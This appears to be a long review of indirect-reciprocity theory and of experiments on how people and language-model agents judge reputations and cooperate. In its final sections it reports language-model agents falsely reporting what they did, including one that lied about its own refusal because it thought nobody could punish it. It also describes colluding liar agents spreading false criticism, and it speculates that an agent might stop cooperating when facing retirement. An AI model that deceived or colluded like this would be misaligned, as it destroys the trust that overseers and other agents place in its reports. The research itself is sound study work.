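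Schmid's thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), which reprints this study, also examines what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes any further mistakes. Under standing, consistent standing, simple standing and L5, the population always returns to agreement eventually. Under the other four rules, including stern judging, it can split into two hostile camps. Populations using stern judging or judging were the least likely to recover and took the longest.

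Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had agents compete using all 16 assessment rules that depend only on the donor's act and the recipient's standing. Every agent was a discriminator and saw every act, but made its own errors. Stern judging was never stable, and only three rules could resist all 15 others. The rule under which everybody is bad was always stable, shunning was stable in a narrow range of conditions, and simple standing was stable in a wider one.

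Murase and Hilbe's version of the calculation shows that, when errors are rare, even simple standing is stable only if b is between c and 2c. The upper limit exists because unconditional helpers can do better than discriminators. A discriminator can lose its good label because an observer errs or because it refuses a recipient it wrongly thinks is bad. Each happens with a probability of about a. An unconditional helper avoids the second risk, which gains it ab, but it also helps the fraction 2a of recipients that a discriminator would refuse, which loses it 2ac. Helping everyone therefore does better if b is more than 2c. The archive agent from the first section, with b at 5 and c at 1, would be well outside the stable range.

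### How much agreement is enough?

Real agents would probably share some opinions and not others. Suppose donor and observer have the same opinion of the recipient with probability r and otherwise judge independently. The equation for g under stern judging is then a mixture of the public and private cases:

g = r[gε + (1 − g)(1 − a)] + (1 − r)[g²ε + g(1 − g)(1 − ε + a) + (1 − g)²(1 − a)].

The illustrative figures below are calculated from this equation, with both error rates at 0.01, b at 5 and c at 1. They describe a population of discriminators with one rare defector.

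| Chance r of a shared opinion | Good opinions of a discriminator (g) | Good opinions of a defector | Discriminator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 3.47 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.86 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.88 | 0.14 |

Discriminators need only a little agreement to overtake defectors, with r at about 0.11, or about 0.27 if b/c is only 2. Making the population productive takes much more agreement. At r = 0.11, g is still only 0.56, so agents refuse almost half of all requests. But going from r = 0.9 to full agreement gains almost nothing.

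Simple standing with completely independent opinions gives exactly the same g as stern judging with half of all opinions shared (r = 0.5), for any error rates. When a donor and an observer disagree about the recipient, an observer using stern judging rates the donor bad whatever it does, while one using simple standing does so only if the donor refuses to help. Simple standing is still vulnerable to helpers, because one helper among these simple-standing discriminators would earn 3.87, compared with their 3.47.

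### Gossip

Agents can align their opinions by exchanging them. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much of this exchange stern judging needs. In their model, agents first judge one another privately and then gossip for T rounds. In each round, for each agent it has an opinion about, every agent picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent. With N agents and τ = T/N, gossip multiplies the rate of disagreement by e^(−τ), where e is the base of natural logarithms. This has the same effect as setting r to 1 − e^(−τ) in the example above.

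Let B be b/c and B* be 1/[(1 − 2a)(1 − e)], the minimum b/c with a shared record. Discriminators are then stable against both defectors and helpers if B exceeds B* and τ exceeds

τ* = ln{[2 − B/(B − 1/(2(1 − a)))] × B/(B − B*)}.

With b/c at 5 and both error rates at 2%, as in their main example, τ* is about 0.12, or about 12 rounds of gossip for 100 agents. More errors raise τ*, and a higher b/c lowers it, but never to zero. Murase and Hilbe derive the same threshold and show that gossip above it also protects discriminators against agents that use any other strategy for helping, including random ones. They don't show that it protects against agents that judge by a different rule.

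AI agents would gossip by exchanging messages about other agents, and the number of messages could be a serious problem. The number of gossip rounds needed grows in proportion to the population, and in each round every agent asks about every other agent. For 100 agents, reaching the threshold would take about 118,000 messages after each round of private judgements. Ten times as many agents would need about a thousand times as many messages. Agents could limit their gossip to the peers they expect to meet, but this model doesn't show how well that would work.

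Messages can also be wrong. When Kawakatsu and colleagues added random transmission errors, cooperation required more gossip, and even with unlimited gossip it required a higher b/c than with a perfect shared record. Under stern judging, a bias towards passing on bad opinions as good ones reduced the gossip required. When gossip was very noisy, a strong bias towards passing on good opinions as bad ones had the same effect, because it also made agents agree. Agents in their model pass on only "good" or "bad", whereas the language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gossip in open-ended messages.

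### A public rating body

Kawakatsu and colleagues also modeled gossip from a single source. Each agent adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own. Donor and observer both use the source's opinion with probability Q², so this is mathematically the same as peer-to-peer gossip with r equal to Q². Their source is a randomly chosen agent, but the algebra would be the same for a permanent rating body or registry that judged as accurately as the agents.

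At the threshold for b/c = 5, agents have to consult the source about a third of the time, however many agents there are. In the 100-agent example, that is about 3,300 consultations instead of 118,000 messages. They have to consult the source 71% of the time to raise g to 0.88, and about 95% of the time to raise it to 0.98.

Under stern judging, operators can make things worse for everybody by letting their agents overrule the registry whenever they have seen something for themselves. If each agent trusted its own judgement over the registry 29% of the time, g would fall from 0.98 to 0.88, even if those private judgements were 99% accurate. Agents could still report what they saw to the registry, so that the correction reached everyone.

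Cooperation can survive far worse judgement when agents share one record. If a registry mislabelled 30% of acts at random, g would be 0.70 and cooperation would still be stable for b/c above about 2.5. The strict panels of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, described earlier, address the registry's accuracy. The larger weakness is that the record is worth attacking, because everyone depends on it.

### Taking the donor's point of view

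Another remedy, called empathy or perspective-taking, is for the observer to judge whether the donor acted correctly given what the donor believed. If Z refuses Y because Z thinks Y is bad, the observer approves even if it thinks Y is good. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that this has the same mathematics as a single gossip source, with Q² replaced by the probability that the observer takes the donor's view. So r in the example can also stand for that probability, and the thresholds are again about 0.11 for b/c = 5 and 0.27 for b/c = 2.

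AI agents might do this more easily than people, since a donor could attach the record it relied on to each refusal. But for the remedy to work, the observer needs evidence of the donor's real opinion that it can check. Otherwise a defector could declare every recipient bad, and an observer that believed these claims would approve of 99% of the defector's refusals at a 1% error rate.

### Observing twice before condemning

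An observer could also judge a donor by two acts towards different recipients, and label the donor bad only if it disapproves of both acts. With independent opinions and 1% errors, the earlier equation gives a g of more than 0.999 under stern judging, while only about 2% of observers consider a defector good. A wrong opinion now does damage only if it coincides with another, so mistakes die out instead of doubling. Discriminators do better than defectors whenever b/c is above about 1.02.

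The improvement also lets agents refuse occasionally with little penalty, because one bad act is forgiven. A comparison with outright defectors misses this. With b/c at 5, an agent that refuses one request in twelve at random earns 3.99 per partner, compared with 3.96 for a discriminator. By the same calculation, some shirking is advantageous unless b is more than 25 times c. The incentive is small, but it means that observing twice does not make stern judging evolutionarily stable. Agents would also need twice as many observations, which could be hard to get for an agent that has only just appeared.

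Two other ways to soften the verdict are less promising. According to Schmid's thesis, adding random generosity to the leading eight fails to restore cooperation, because generous acts and verdicts create new disagreements. Replacing good and bad labels with finer scores works better for some rules. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, finer scores made standing, consistent standing and staying prevail more than 80% of the time, but stern judging still failed to evolve because it could hardly ever displace defectors.

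### Sharing within groups and between them

Agents may share a record with only some other agents, for instance if each platform keeps its own registry. Kessinger and colleagues modelled groups of this kind, as described earlier. Suppose two groups of equal size both use stern judging, deal freely with each other, and judge different acts. With 1% errors, the equations for this case predict that 98% of opinions within each group will be good, but only about 47% of opinions between groups, which is no better than chance.

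The bias arises even though no agent in this example prefers its own group. Members of the same group always agree about the recipient, while an outsider acts on a different record and often appears to help or refuse the wrong agents. Overall, about 72% of encounters end in help, and a defector would still earn less than a discriminator. Dividing the agents into more groups lowers the share of good opinions, to only about 55% with ten equal groups, because nearly all encounters are then with outsiders. Better registries would not fix this unless they also exchanged their labels, because agents that deal with strangers need the groups to agree.

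### Judges built on the same model

Many AI agents could run on copies of the same model, and these copies would probably judge the same act in similar ways without exchanging messages. But this helps them agree only if they also see the same acts and start from the same labels. Two perfect copies that watched a donor deal with different recipients could still judge the donor differently. In the independent case, g falls to 1/2 even if observers never make an assessment error, as long as intended help sometimes fails.

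If agents do have common evidence, copies of one model can share its mistakes as well as its opinions. The public algebra shows that random shared mistakes are tolerable, because the next act gives a mislabelled agent a new chance. But it assumes that mistakes are independent from one act to the next, which may not be true of a model with a blind spot. Suppose the model always misreads one agent's help as a refusal, perhaps because the agent returns its results in an unusual format. That agent will get a bad label each time it helps someone in good standing, and every other agent will agree with the label. Judges built on different models might disagree and expose the mistake, but under stern judging their disagreement would also damage other agents' standing. One way around this is to have several different models judge each act and publish a single verdict, so that they can disagree before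 the label is recorded.

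## Do people or language models judge this way unprompted?

People and language models mostly do not judge this way unprompted. Both approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, as all four basic rules require. But they also usually approve of helping a bad recipient, which gives the donor a bad label under stern judging. They are divided about refusing a bad recipient.

Under both stern judging and simple standing, observers should excuse a donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Stern judging also requires them to condemn a donor that helps one, but simple standing does not. Experiments can test for both judgments, but researchers have argued mostly about the excuse, which they call "justified defection". We therefore know less about whether people condemn donors that help bad recipients, which they would have to do to count as stern judges.

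### Whom people help

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people follow image scoring or Sugden's standing rule. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each group in their experiment contained one player secretly instructed to refuse help. Anyone who refused to help this player had a good excuse, which should have protected their reputation under the standing rule but not under image scoring. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, summarise the result as showing no effect of information about a recipient's own recipients. They suggest that such detailed histories may be too taxing to process.

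In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) gave donors less information to process. Each donor learned what the recipient had done in their last decision, and what the recipient's partner in that decision had done in their own previous one. Gaudeul and colleagues ran a modified version with 168 people in groups of 12, in which nobody met the same partner twice. They also recalculated the earlier results from the original data. The table shows how often donors helped each kind of recipient. A "helper" or "refuser" is someone who helped or refused in their previous decision.

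| Recipient's last act | Bolton and colleagues, b/c = 5 | Gaudeul and colleagues, b/c = 5 | Gaudeul and colleagues, b/c = 2.5 | Bolton and colleagues, b/c = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% | 86% | 82% | 66% |
| Helped a refuser | 77% | 85% | 69% | 50% |
| Refused a helper | 50% | 47% | 47% | 26% |
| Refused a refuser | 71% | 49% | 40% | 31% |

In all four columns, people helped someone who had helped a refuser more often than someone who had refused one, the opposite of what stern judges would do.

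There is little sign of an excuse either. The largest difference that would suggest one, 71% against 50% in the first column, comes from only seven and ten decisions. With many more decisions, Gaudeul and colleagues found almost no difference at the lower cost and a small one in the opposite direction at the higher cost.

Donors were less likely to help people who had helped a refuser than people who had helped a helper, by 13 to 16 percentage points in three of the columns. This could be mild disapproval, but the gap is not robust. In rounds 5 and 11, Gaudeul and colleagues asked everyone whether they would help someone with each of the four histories. In round 11, both rates were 77% at the higher cost, and they were ten points apart at the lower cost.

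Those two rounds also show each person's complete strategy. The table adds together the results from both cost levels and lists the rule whose good labels match each pattern of help.

| Recipients the person would help | Matching assessment rule | People in round 5 | People in round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who had helped | Image scoring | 63 | 46 |
| Everyone | None | 41 | 48 |
| Everyone except those who refused a helper | Simple standing | 16 | 16 |
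| Everyone except those who refused a refuser | None | 15 | 19 |
| Only those who helped a helper | Shunning | 5 | 10 |
| Those who helped a helper or refused a refuser | Stern judging | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | None | 19 | 18 |

Only one of the 168 people chose the stern judging pattern, and only in one of the two rounds. The excuse hardly affected the averages because, as the table shows, about as many people punished only justified refusals as punished only unjustified ones.

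Gaudeul and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the lack of stern judges. In their model, people respond directly to each other's recent acts, without shared labels, and several strategies can coexist. No stable cooperative mix includes refusing people who helped a refuser, because most people with that history are cooperators. They also point to eleventh-century Mediterranean traders, who agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If another agent then cheated that agent, the traders did not consider him a cheat. They therefore excused harm to someone in bad standing, as simple standing does.

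### What people look up

Swakman and colleagues found much better evidence for the excuse. They had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250, so b/c was only 1.25. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups they could check what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions. In half of those 12 groups, checking cost five points.

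Donors mostly asked about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when looking was free and 87.5% when it cost something. The answers affected whether donors helped. By the study's regression estimates, the odds of getting help were about 16 times higher for a recipient who had refused someone with a record of three refusals than for one who had refused someone with a record of three acts of help.

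When donors checked the record of someone the recipient had helped, their odds of helping the recipient were about 2.8 times higher if that person had helped three times than if that person had never helped. Recipients therefore faced some penalty for helping the bad, but the effect was much weaker than for refusals. Swakman and colleagues also analysed each donor separately. Of those who used this extra information, all but one responded to it when judging refusals, and one responded to it when judging help. The test may have missed a few people, since it required at least five requests for information about the type of act being judged, and donors made these requests half as often for help as for refusals.

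Swakman's participants could choose whether to look, and those who looked at a refusal presumably cared about the reason for it. That may be why the excuse is so much clearer in this data than in that of Gaudeul and colleagues, who showed everyone the same information. Many of Swakman's participants still relied only on what the recipient had done.

### How people rate donors

Decisions to help are an imperfect measure of judgement. Someone can think that a refusal was justified and still keep the money. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate donors without playing the game themselves. They ran three experiments with 200 Japanese crowdworkers each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, someone asks a neighbour for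 personal advice, and in the third, two anonymous players take part in a giving game. Participants rated how reliable, likeable and sympathetic the donor seemed, for a total between 3 and 15. These are the median totals:

| Donor's act | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
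| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People rated helping a bad recipient almost as highly as helping a good one. Refusing a bad recipient got a 9 every time, the middle of the scale. The ratings for this act had a single peak in the middle, whereas a mix of image scorers and people following simple standing should have produced two peaks. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement, though they concede that a neutral rating could also mean "don't know".

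A neutral verdict could leave the donor's previous standing unchanged. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, tested this by also varying the donor's reputation. Donors and recipients could each be good, bad or unknown, and the donor either helped or refused, which gave 18 scenes. Each participant rated one. Helping raised the donor by one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, whatever the recipient's reputation. Refusing to help lowered the donor by one level unless the recipient was bad, when it had no effect.

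This is essentially the rule called standing in the table of the leading eight, with a third label added. Under standing, a bad donor cannot clear its name by refusing a bad recipient. In the same paper's simulation, where the population shared this rule and its labels and b was three times c, agents ended up mostly helping good and neutral recipients, and nearly all encounters ended in help. So the rule that people seem to use can sustain cooperation without condemning anyone for helping, at least with a shared record.

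### Twenty-one language models

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 language models to judge the same four situations. Each prompt describes two people the model supposedly knows and assigns it a good or bad opinion of the first. The second person then helps or refuses to help the first, and the model has to say whether its opinion of the second is "good" or "bad".

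The 43,200 prompts covered every combination of five wordings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine contexts, two acts and two reputations. The contexts ranged from no detail at all to a person who needs money to eat. For each of the four combinations of act and reputation, Pires and colleagues calculated the share of a model's answers that were "good", counting "neutral" as half and discarding answers they could not classify. These four shares are the model's assessment rule. The prompts never mention the donor's own reputation, so they cannot show whether a model would take it into account.

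The models largely agreed about good recipients. All but two always approved of helping them. When someone refused to help them, all but one disapproved at least 75% of the time. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everything. The table shows how often some of the models approved of the other three acts, with the four basic rules for comparison.

| Rule or model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
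|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simple standing | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Image scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shunning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% |

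Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95% of the time, and average approval across all 21 was 88%. The models approved of refusing a bad recipient 42% of the time on average, ranging from 1% to 84%. Like people, then, the models mostly approve of helping bad recipients and are divided about refusing them.

Within most model families, newer and larger versions judged less by image scoring and more by simple standing. There were large exceptions, and the two Claude models in the table differed greatly from each other.

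Some of the averages combine widely varying results. The models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete kind of help and spelled out its costs and benefits than when it was vague. Changing the apparent gender or region of the names changed the results by up to nearly 10%. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, was among the most sensitive to such details, so its judgments weren't consistent either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused, and their figures cover only the cases they did judge.

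### What the models' rules would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated evolving populations of 100 that adopt a given rule, with the usual three strategies, b/c at 5 and both error rates at 1%. Under public assessment, about 96% of encounters ended in help in the long run for rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which corresponds to help in about 50% to 75% of encounters.

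Discriminators keep their good standing equally well under stern judging and simple standing, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.75 must come from changes in the mix of strategies. The likely cause is that unconditional helpers spread under simple standing.

Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced more cooperation than any other model's under public assessment, but almost none under private assessment, because observers who disagree about a recipient then disagree about the donor. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level under both. The shift in newer models towards simple standing is therefore an improvement only if agents share a record. Without a shared record, only rules near image scoring kept any cooperation going in these simulations.

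A model's verdicts on how good recipients are treated also matter. GPT-4o looks close to simple standing if we consider only bad recipients, but its rule led to little cooperation because it approved of a fifth of refusals to help good recipients. Grok 2 did well even though it fits none of the four rules.

These simulations assume that everyone consults the same model and always accepts its verdict. They also treat a figure such as 27% as a chance that applies independently to each act. But Pires and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the same prompt give the same answer, so the 27% mostly reflects differences between prompts. A model could therefore judge the same agents harshly over and over, like the model with a blind spot described earlier.

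### Can a prompt change the rule?

Pires and colleagues also tested four instructions, adding one at a time to the prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the four models approved of each act. A shift towards stern judging would produce a negative number in the third column and a positive number in the fourth.

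| Instruction | What the model should consider | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | What would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as it does | −19 | −10 |
| Empathising | What it would have done in the donor's place | −8 | +6 |
| Signalling | Whether its opinion rewards cooperation and discourages refusal | −14 | −16 |
| Motivation | That its opinion can affect whether others help, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation | +12 | −9 |

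The instruction to empathise moved the models' combined results towards stern judging on both counts, but only because two models changed in different ways. Phi-4 became more willing to excuse refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B became less willing to approve of help for anyone, good or bad. No instruction moved any one of the four models towards stern judging on both counts.

The motivation prompt, which told models to maximise cooperation, moved them towards image scoring and away from the rule that produced the most cooperation in the public simulations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. When a different prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to imagine everyone judging as it did, its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

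None of these instructions told a model that refusing might be right. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts that did. In their game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pool, which then grows and is divided equally among them. According to their analysis, the rules that best sustain cooperation in this game all let a good player withhold its contribution if exactly one of the other two is bad.

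With only the basics of the game in the prompt, both models approved of nearly every contribution and disapproved of nearly every refusal to contribute, much as image scoring would. Wei and colleagues then added to the prompt either the common features of the leading eight or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riders, and that withholding could be acceptable for that purpose. With either addition, the models approved less often of contributing and more often of withholding when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, they excused withholding in a minority of cases.

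The prompt about the leading eight excused refusing to help the bad but did not mention helping them, yet the models became less willing to approve of such help. This suggests that giving a model a reason to punish can move it some way towards stern judging, whereas giving it only the goal of cooperation had the opposite effect in the earlier study.

Wei and colleagues' paper is from 2026, but they queried the models between September and December 2025. Neither study includes a model released in 2026. Versions of the same model family differed so much that these results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

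### From judging people to judging agents

Neither study told the models that they were judging AI agents. The prompts in Pires and colleagues describe people with ordinary names, some of whom need money for food. A model might well be more willing to excuse a refusal when a program is asking for an archive to be searched. The strong effect of context makes this plausible, but these data are not enough to estimate the size of the effect.

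Wei and colleagues removed most of the human detail from their prompts, which describe "players" with "status tags" and call the two acts X and Y. The models still judged much like image scorers, so sympathy for a person in need cannot fully explain why they approved of helping bad players. This is only indirect evidence about the archive agent, because a contribution to a pool also benefits any good player in the group, while a search benefits only the agent that asked for it.

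"Bad" would also mean something different for agents. Pires and colleagues gave the models a bad opinion of the recipient but no reason for it. An agent's record could show that it had refused nine good agents in a row, and a model might take that more seriously than an unexplained bad opinion. An experiment on agents would need to vary both the label and the evidence behind it.

Agents with different defaults could disagree about a donor even if they all saw the same acts and the same labels. If one operator's agent judged with Llama 3.3 70B and another's with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the approval rates in the table were independent probabilities, the two agents would disagree about 71% of donors that help a bad recipient and 74% of those that refuse to help one, compared with 3% of those that refuse to help a good one. Operators could avoid this by agreeing on a rule and applying it in ordinary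 code, since stern judging needs only the act and the recipient's standing. The models would then only have to determine whether an agent had helped.

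## Does reputation make groups of AI agents cooperate?

Reputation has made groups of AI agents cooperate in most experiments so far, provided the agents expect the game to continue and can all read the record. But hardly any of these experiments used stern judging. Usually the recipient judged the donor, or a score counted the donor's past acts, and the design did not make either depend on whether the recipient deserved help.

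### Gossip in five tones

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* contains the most detailed experiment. Nine language-model agents played the donation game with b at 5 and c at 1. Each agent met every other agent once, four times as donor and four times as recipient, so no recipient could repay its donor. The researchers told each agent that it was self-interested, rational and far-sighted and that the game would continue indefinitely, although they stopped it after 36 encounters.

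Only the two partners saw what the donor did. The recipient then chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a public message of up to 150 words about the donor. All agents could read every message, and each remembered its own encounters. The comparison condition had no messages, so only the recipient learned what the donor had done.

The recipient was therefore the judge. It was prompted to consider the donor's past behaviour and its own future payoff, but not whether it deserved help. If a good donor refused to help a known defector, the defector could write the public verdict on that refusal. Other agents could have checked the defector's record before believing the verdict, but they weren't prompted to.

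### When helping pays

The agents in this game discount the future, so a payoff one encounter later counts only γ times as much as one now. Suppose an agent always helps, and others help it as long as it does. Starting as a donor, it pays c, then receives b, then pays c again, and so on. The total is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on, so helping is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, or 0.2 in this game. The same threshold applies to learning agents under the leading eight. Without public messages, helping is never worthwhile. It also isn't worthwhile in a game with a known last round, because nobody has a reason to help in that round, and therefore nobody does in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

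The paper's proof for the gossip game has a gap, which is an old problem with image scoring. In the proof, agents help anyone who has never been reported for refusing to help, and recipients truthfully report what their donors did. A donor that refuses a known defector, as the strategy requires, therefore loses all future help. If its future partners have clean records, it would do better to help the defector, so the strategy is not an equilibrium.

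The threshold γ ≥ c/b still holds if donors are judged partly on the recipient's standing. Under stern judging, a donor that refuses to help a bad recipient gets a good label. A donor that meets a good recipient compares giving up c now with receiving help worth γb at its next encounter, so the threshold is the same whatever anyone did earlier. Simple standing gives the same result. This fix follows from the rules and is not in the paper, whose agents had no such rule.

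### Eight models with and without gossip

The table shows how often donors helped in the indefinite game with γ at 0.99. The last three columns show results from variations, which the following subsections explain.

| Model | No messages | Gossip | One-bit signals with an agreed meaning | One-bit signals without one | Gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
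| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, and the increase was very large in most of them. The figures for Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and Gemini are rough, because each is an average of five runs and has a standard error of 16 to 24 percentage points.

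The models did not all cooperate for the same reason. When the prompt announced a last round, which removes the incentive to help, GPT-4o Mini still helped 96% of the time with gossip and LLaMA 4 Maverick 54%. The other six models helped at most 2% of the time. With γ at 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini always helped. GPT-4o Mini seems to help largely regardless of incentives, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini respond to them much as the theory predicts.

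An agent that responds to incentives is harder to exploit, but its good behaviour depends on expecting future interactions. It might stop helping once it learned that its operator was about to retire it. An agent like GPT-4o Mini would keep helping, but it resembles the unconditional helpers that let defectors spread in the evolutionary models.

Reputation can also increase cooperation outside the donation game. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and buyers posted public reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. GPT-4o Mini's agents earned about the same with or without reviews. Buyers had no reputations, so a seller's rating could not depend on whom it had served.

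All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. The agents got substantial guidance from their prompts, which included a reminder that messages could affect how others treated a donor later and an explanation of how to look for an equilibrium. Removing the explanation of equilibria made little difference to most models, though LLaMA's cooperation fell from 94% to 58%. Removing the agents' written reflections on earlier rounds reduced cooperation to zero for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B but left it above 95% for the other six.

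### Liars

In the theory, recipients have no reason to either lie or tell the truth about their donors, because their messages don't affect their own payoffs. Some agents misreported without being told to. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3-235B agent accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also tested deliberate attacks. In one test, an agent always refused to help, and the others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. But this agent never posted messages, so it also never complained about the agents that justifiably refused to help it. The test therefore left out the case where a rule that ignores the recipient's standing does the most harm.

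In a harder test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. An agent that has helped a liar and then reads the liar's claim that it refused knows not to trust that liar again. Agents without that experience have only the messages to help them decide whom to believe.

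Earning more than the liars is also a weak test, because the ordinary agents could pass it while helping one another much less than before. If the main game's rules also applied here, the liars had few chances to praise one another falsely, because a recipient writes only about its own donor and no pair meets twice. A larger ring would have many more chances.

In the last column of the table, donors could also report their own acts, truthfully or not. Five models still helped at least 71% of the time, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, always helped and always told the truth. LLaMA, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B lost most or all of what they had gained from gossip. They were also the least honest, with truthful reports in 15%, 49% and 36% of cases. In one example, a Qwen3-235B agent refused to help in its first encounter but reported that it had cooperated, reasoning that without any history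 nobody could credibly punish it.

### Is a one-bit label enough?

Stern judging needs only two labels, so it matters whether agents can cooperate without written messages. In another variation, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 about the donor. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four of the models helped at least 99% of the time, which was as often as with full gossip or slightly more often. The other four helped 13 to 33 percentage points less often than with full gossip.

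*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that binary signals cannot fully replace open-ended gossip. The evidence is weak, because all four drops are about the size of their standard errors or only a little larger.

The evidence that agents need a shared meaning is much stronger. Without the explanation, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20% and LLaMA's from 81% to 10%. One o4-mini donor explained its refusal by saying that nobody knew how to interpret the signals, so a good one might not bring it help later. A registry of one-bit labels could therefore work for at least some language models, but its operators would have to tell every agent what the labels mean. For stern judging, they would have to explain that a donor can earn a good label by refusing to help.

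### Scores, gossip networks and cutting ties

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested in isolation whether agents treat strangers differently according to their scores, a step that every reputation system depends on. Five small open-weight models each played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each model saw its opponent's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history of the opponent's acts. The researchers generated the scores, so no agent judged anyone. They used image scoring, which takes no account of whom an opponent had defected on.

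Models trained to reason step by step cooperated with high-scoring opponents 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, the gap was 37 points. Telling a model that future opponents would see its choice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. So these models responded much more to other agents' reputations than to the effect of a choice on their own. When their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score than against those one point lower, perhaps because such opponents looked easier to exploit.

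In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied language-model agents that played the donation game, with strategies passing from one generation to the next. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the agents had central access to information about other agents' interactions, and cooperation could emerge over the generations but depended on favourable starting conditions. The game had a known end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium.

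*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central record with opinions held by each agent. In its system, RepuNet, every agent keeps a short text and a score between −1 and 1 for each agent it has met or heard about. After an encounter, an agent updates its opinion of its partner based on what happened and its previous opinion, and it can pass the news on as gossip. A language model makes these judgements from prompts, without a fixed assessment rule. The update does not explicitly take into account whether the partner was dealing with someone who deserved cooperation.

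Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in the prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing scenario and an investment game. In all three, cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and survived with it. Cooperative agents formed lasting clusters and isolated exploiters, and removing any one component of RepuNet reduced cooperation. The agents preferred to share good news about others, which could let a defector keep finding partners that haven't heard about its defections.

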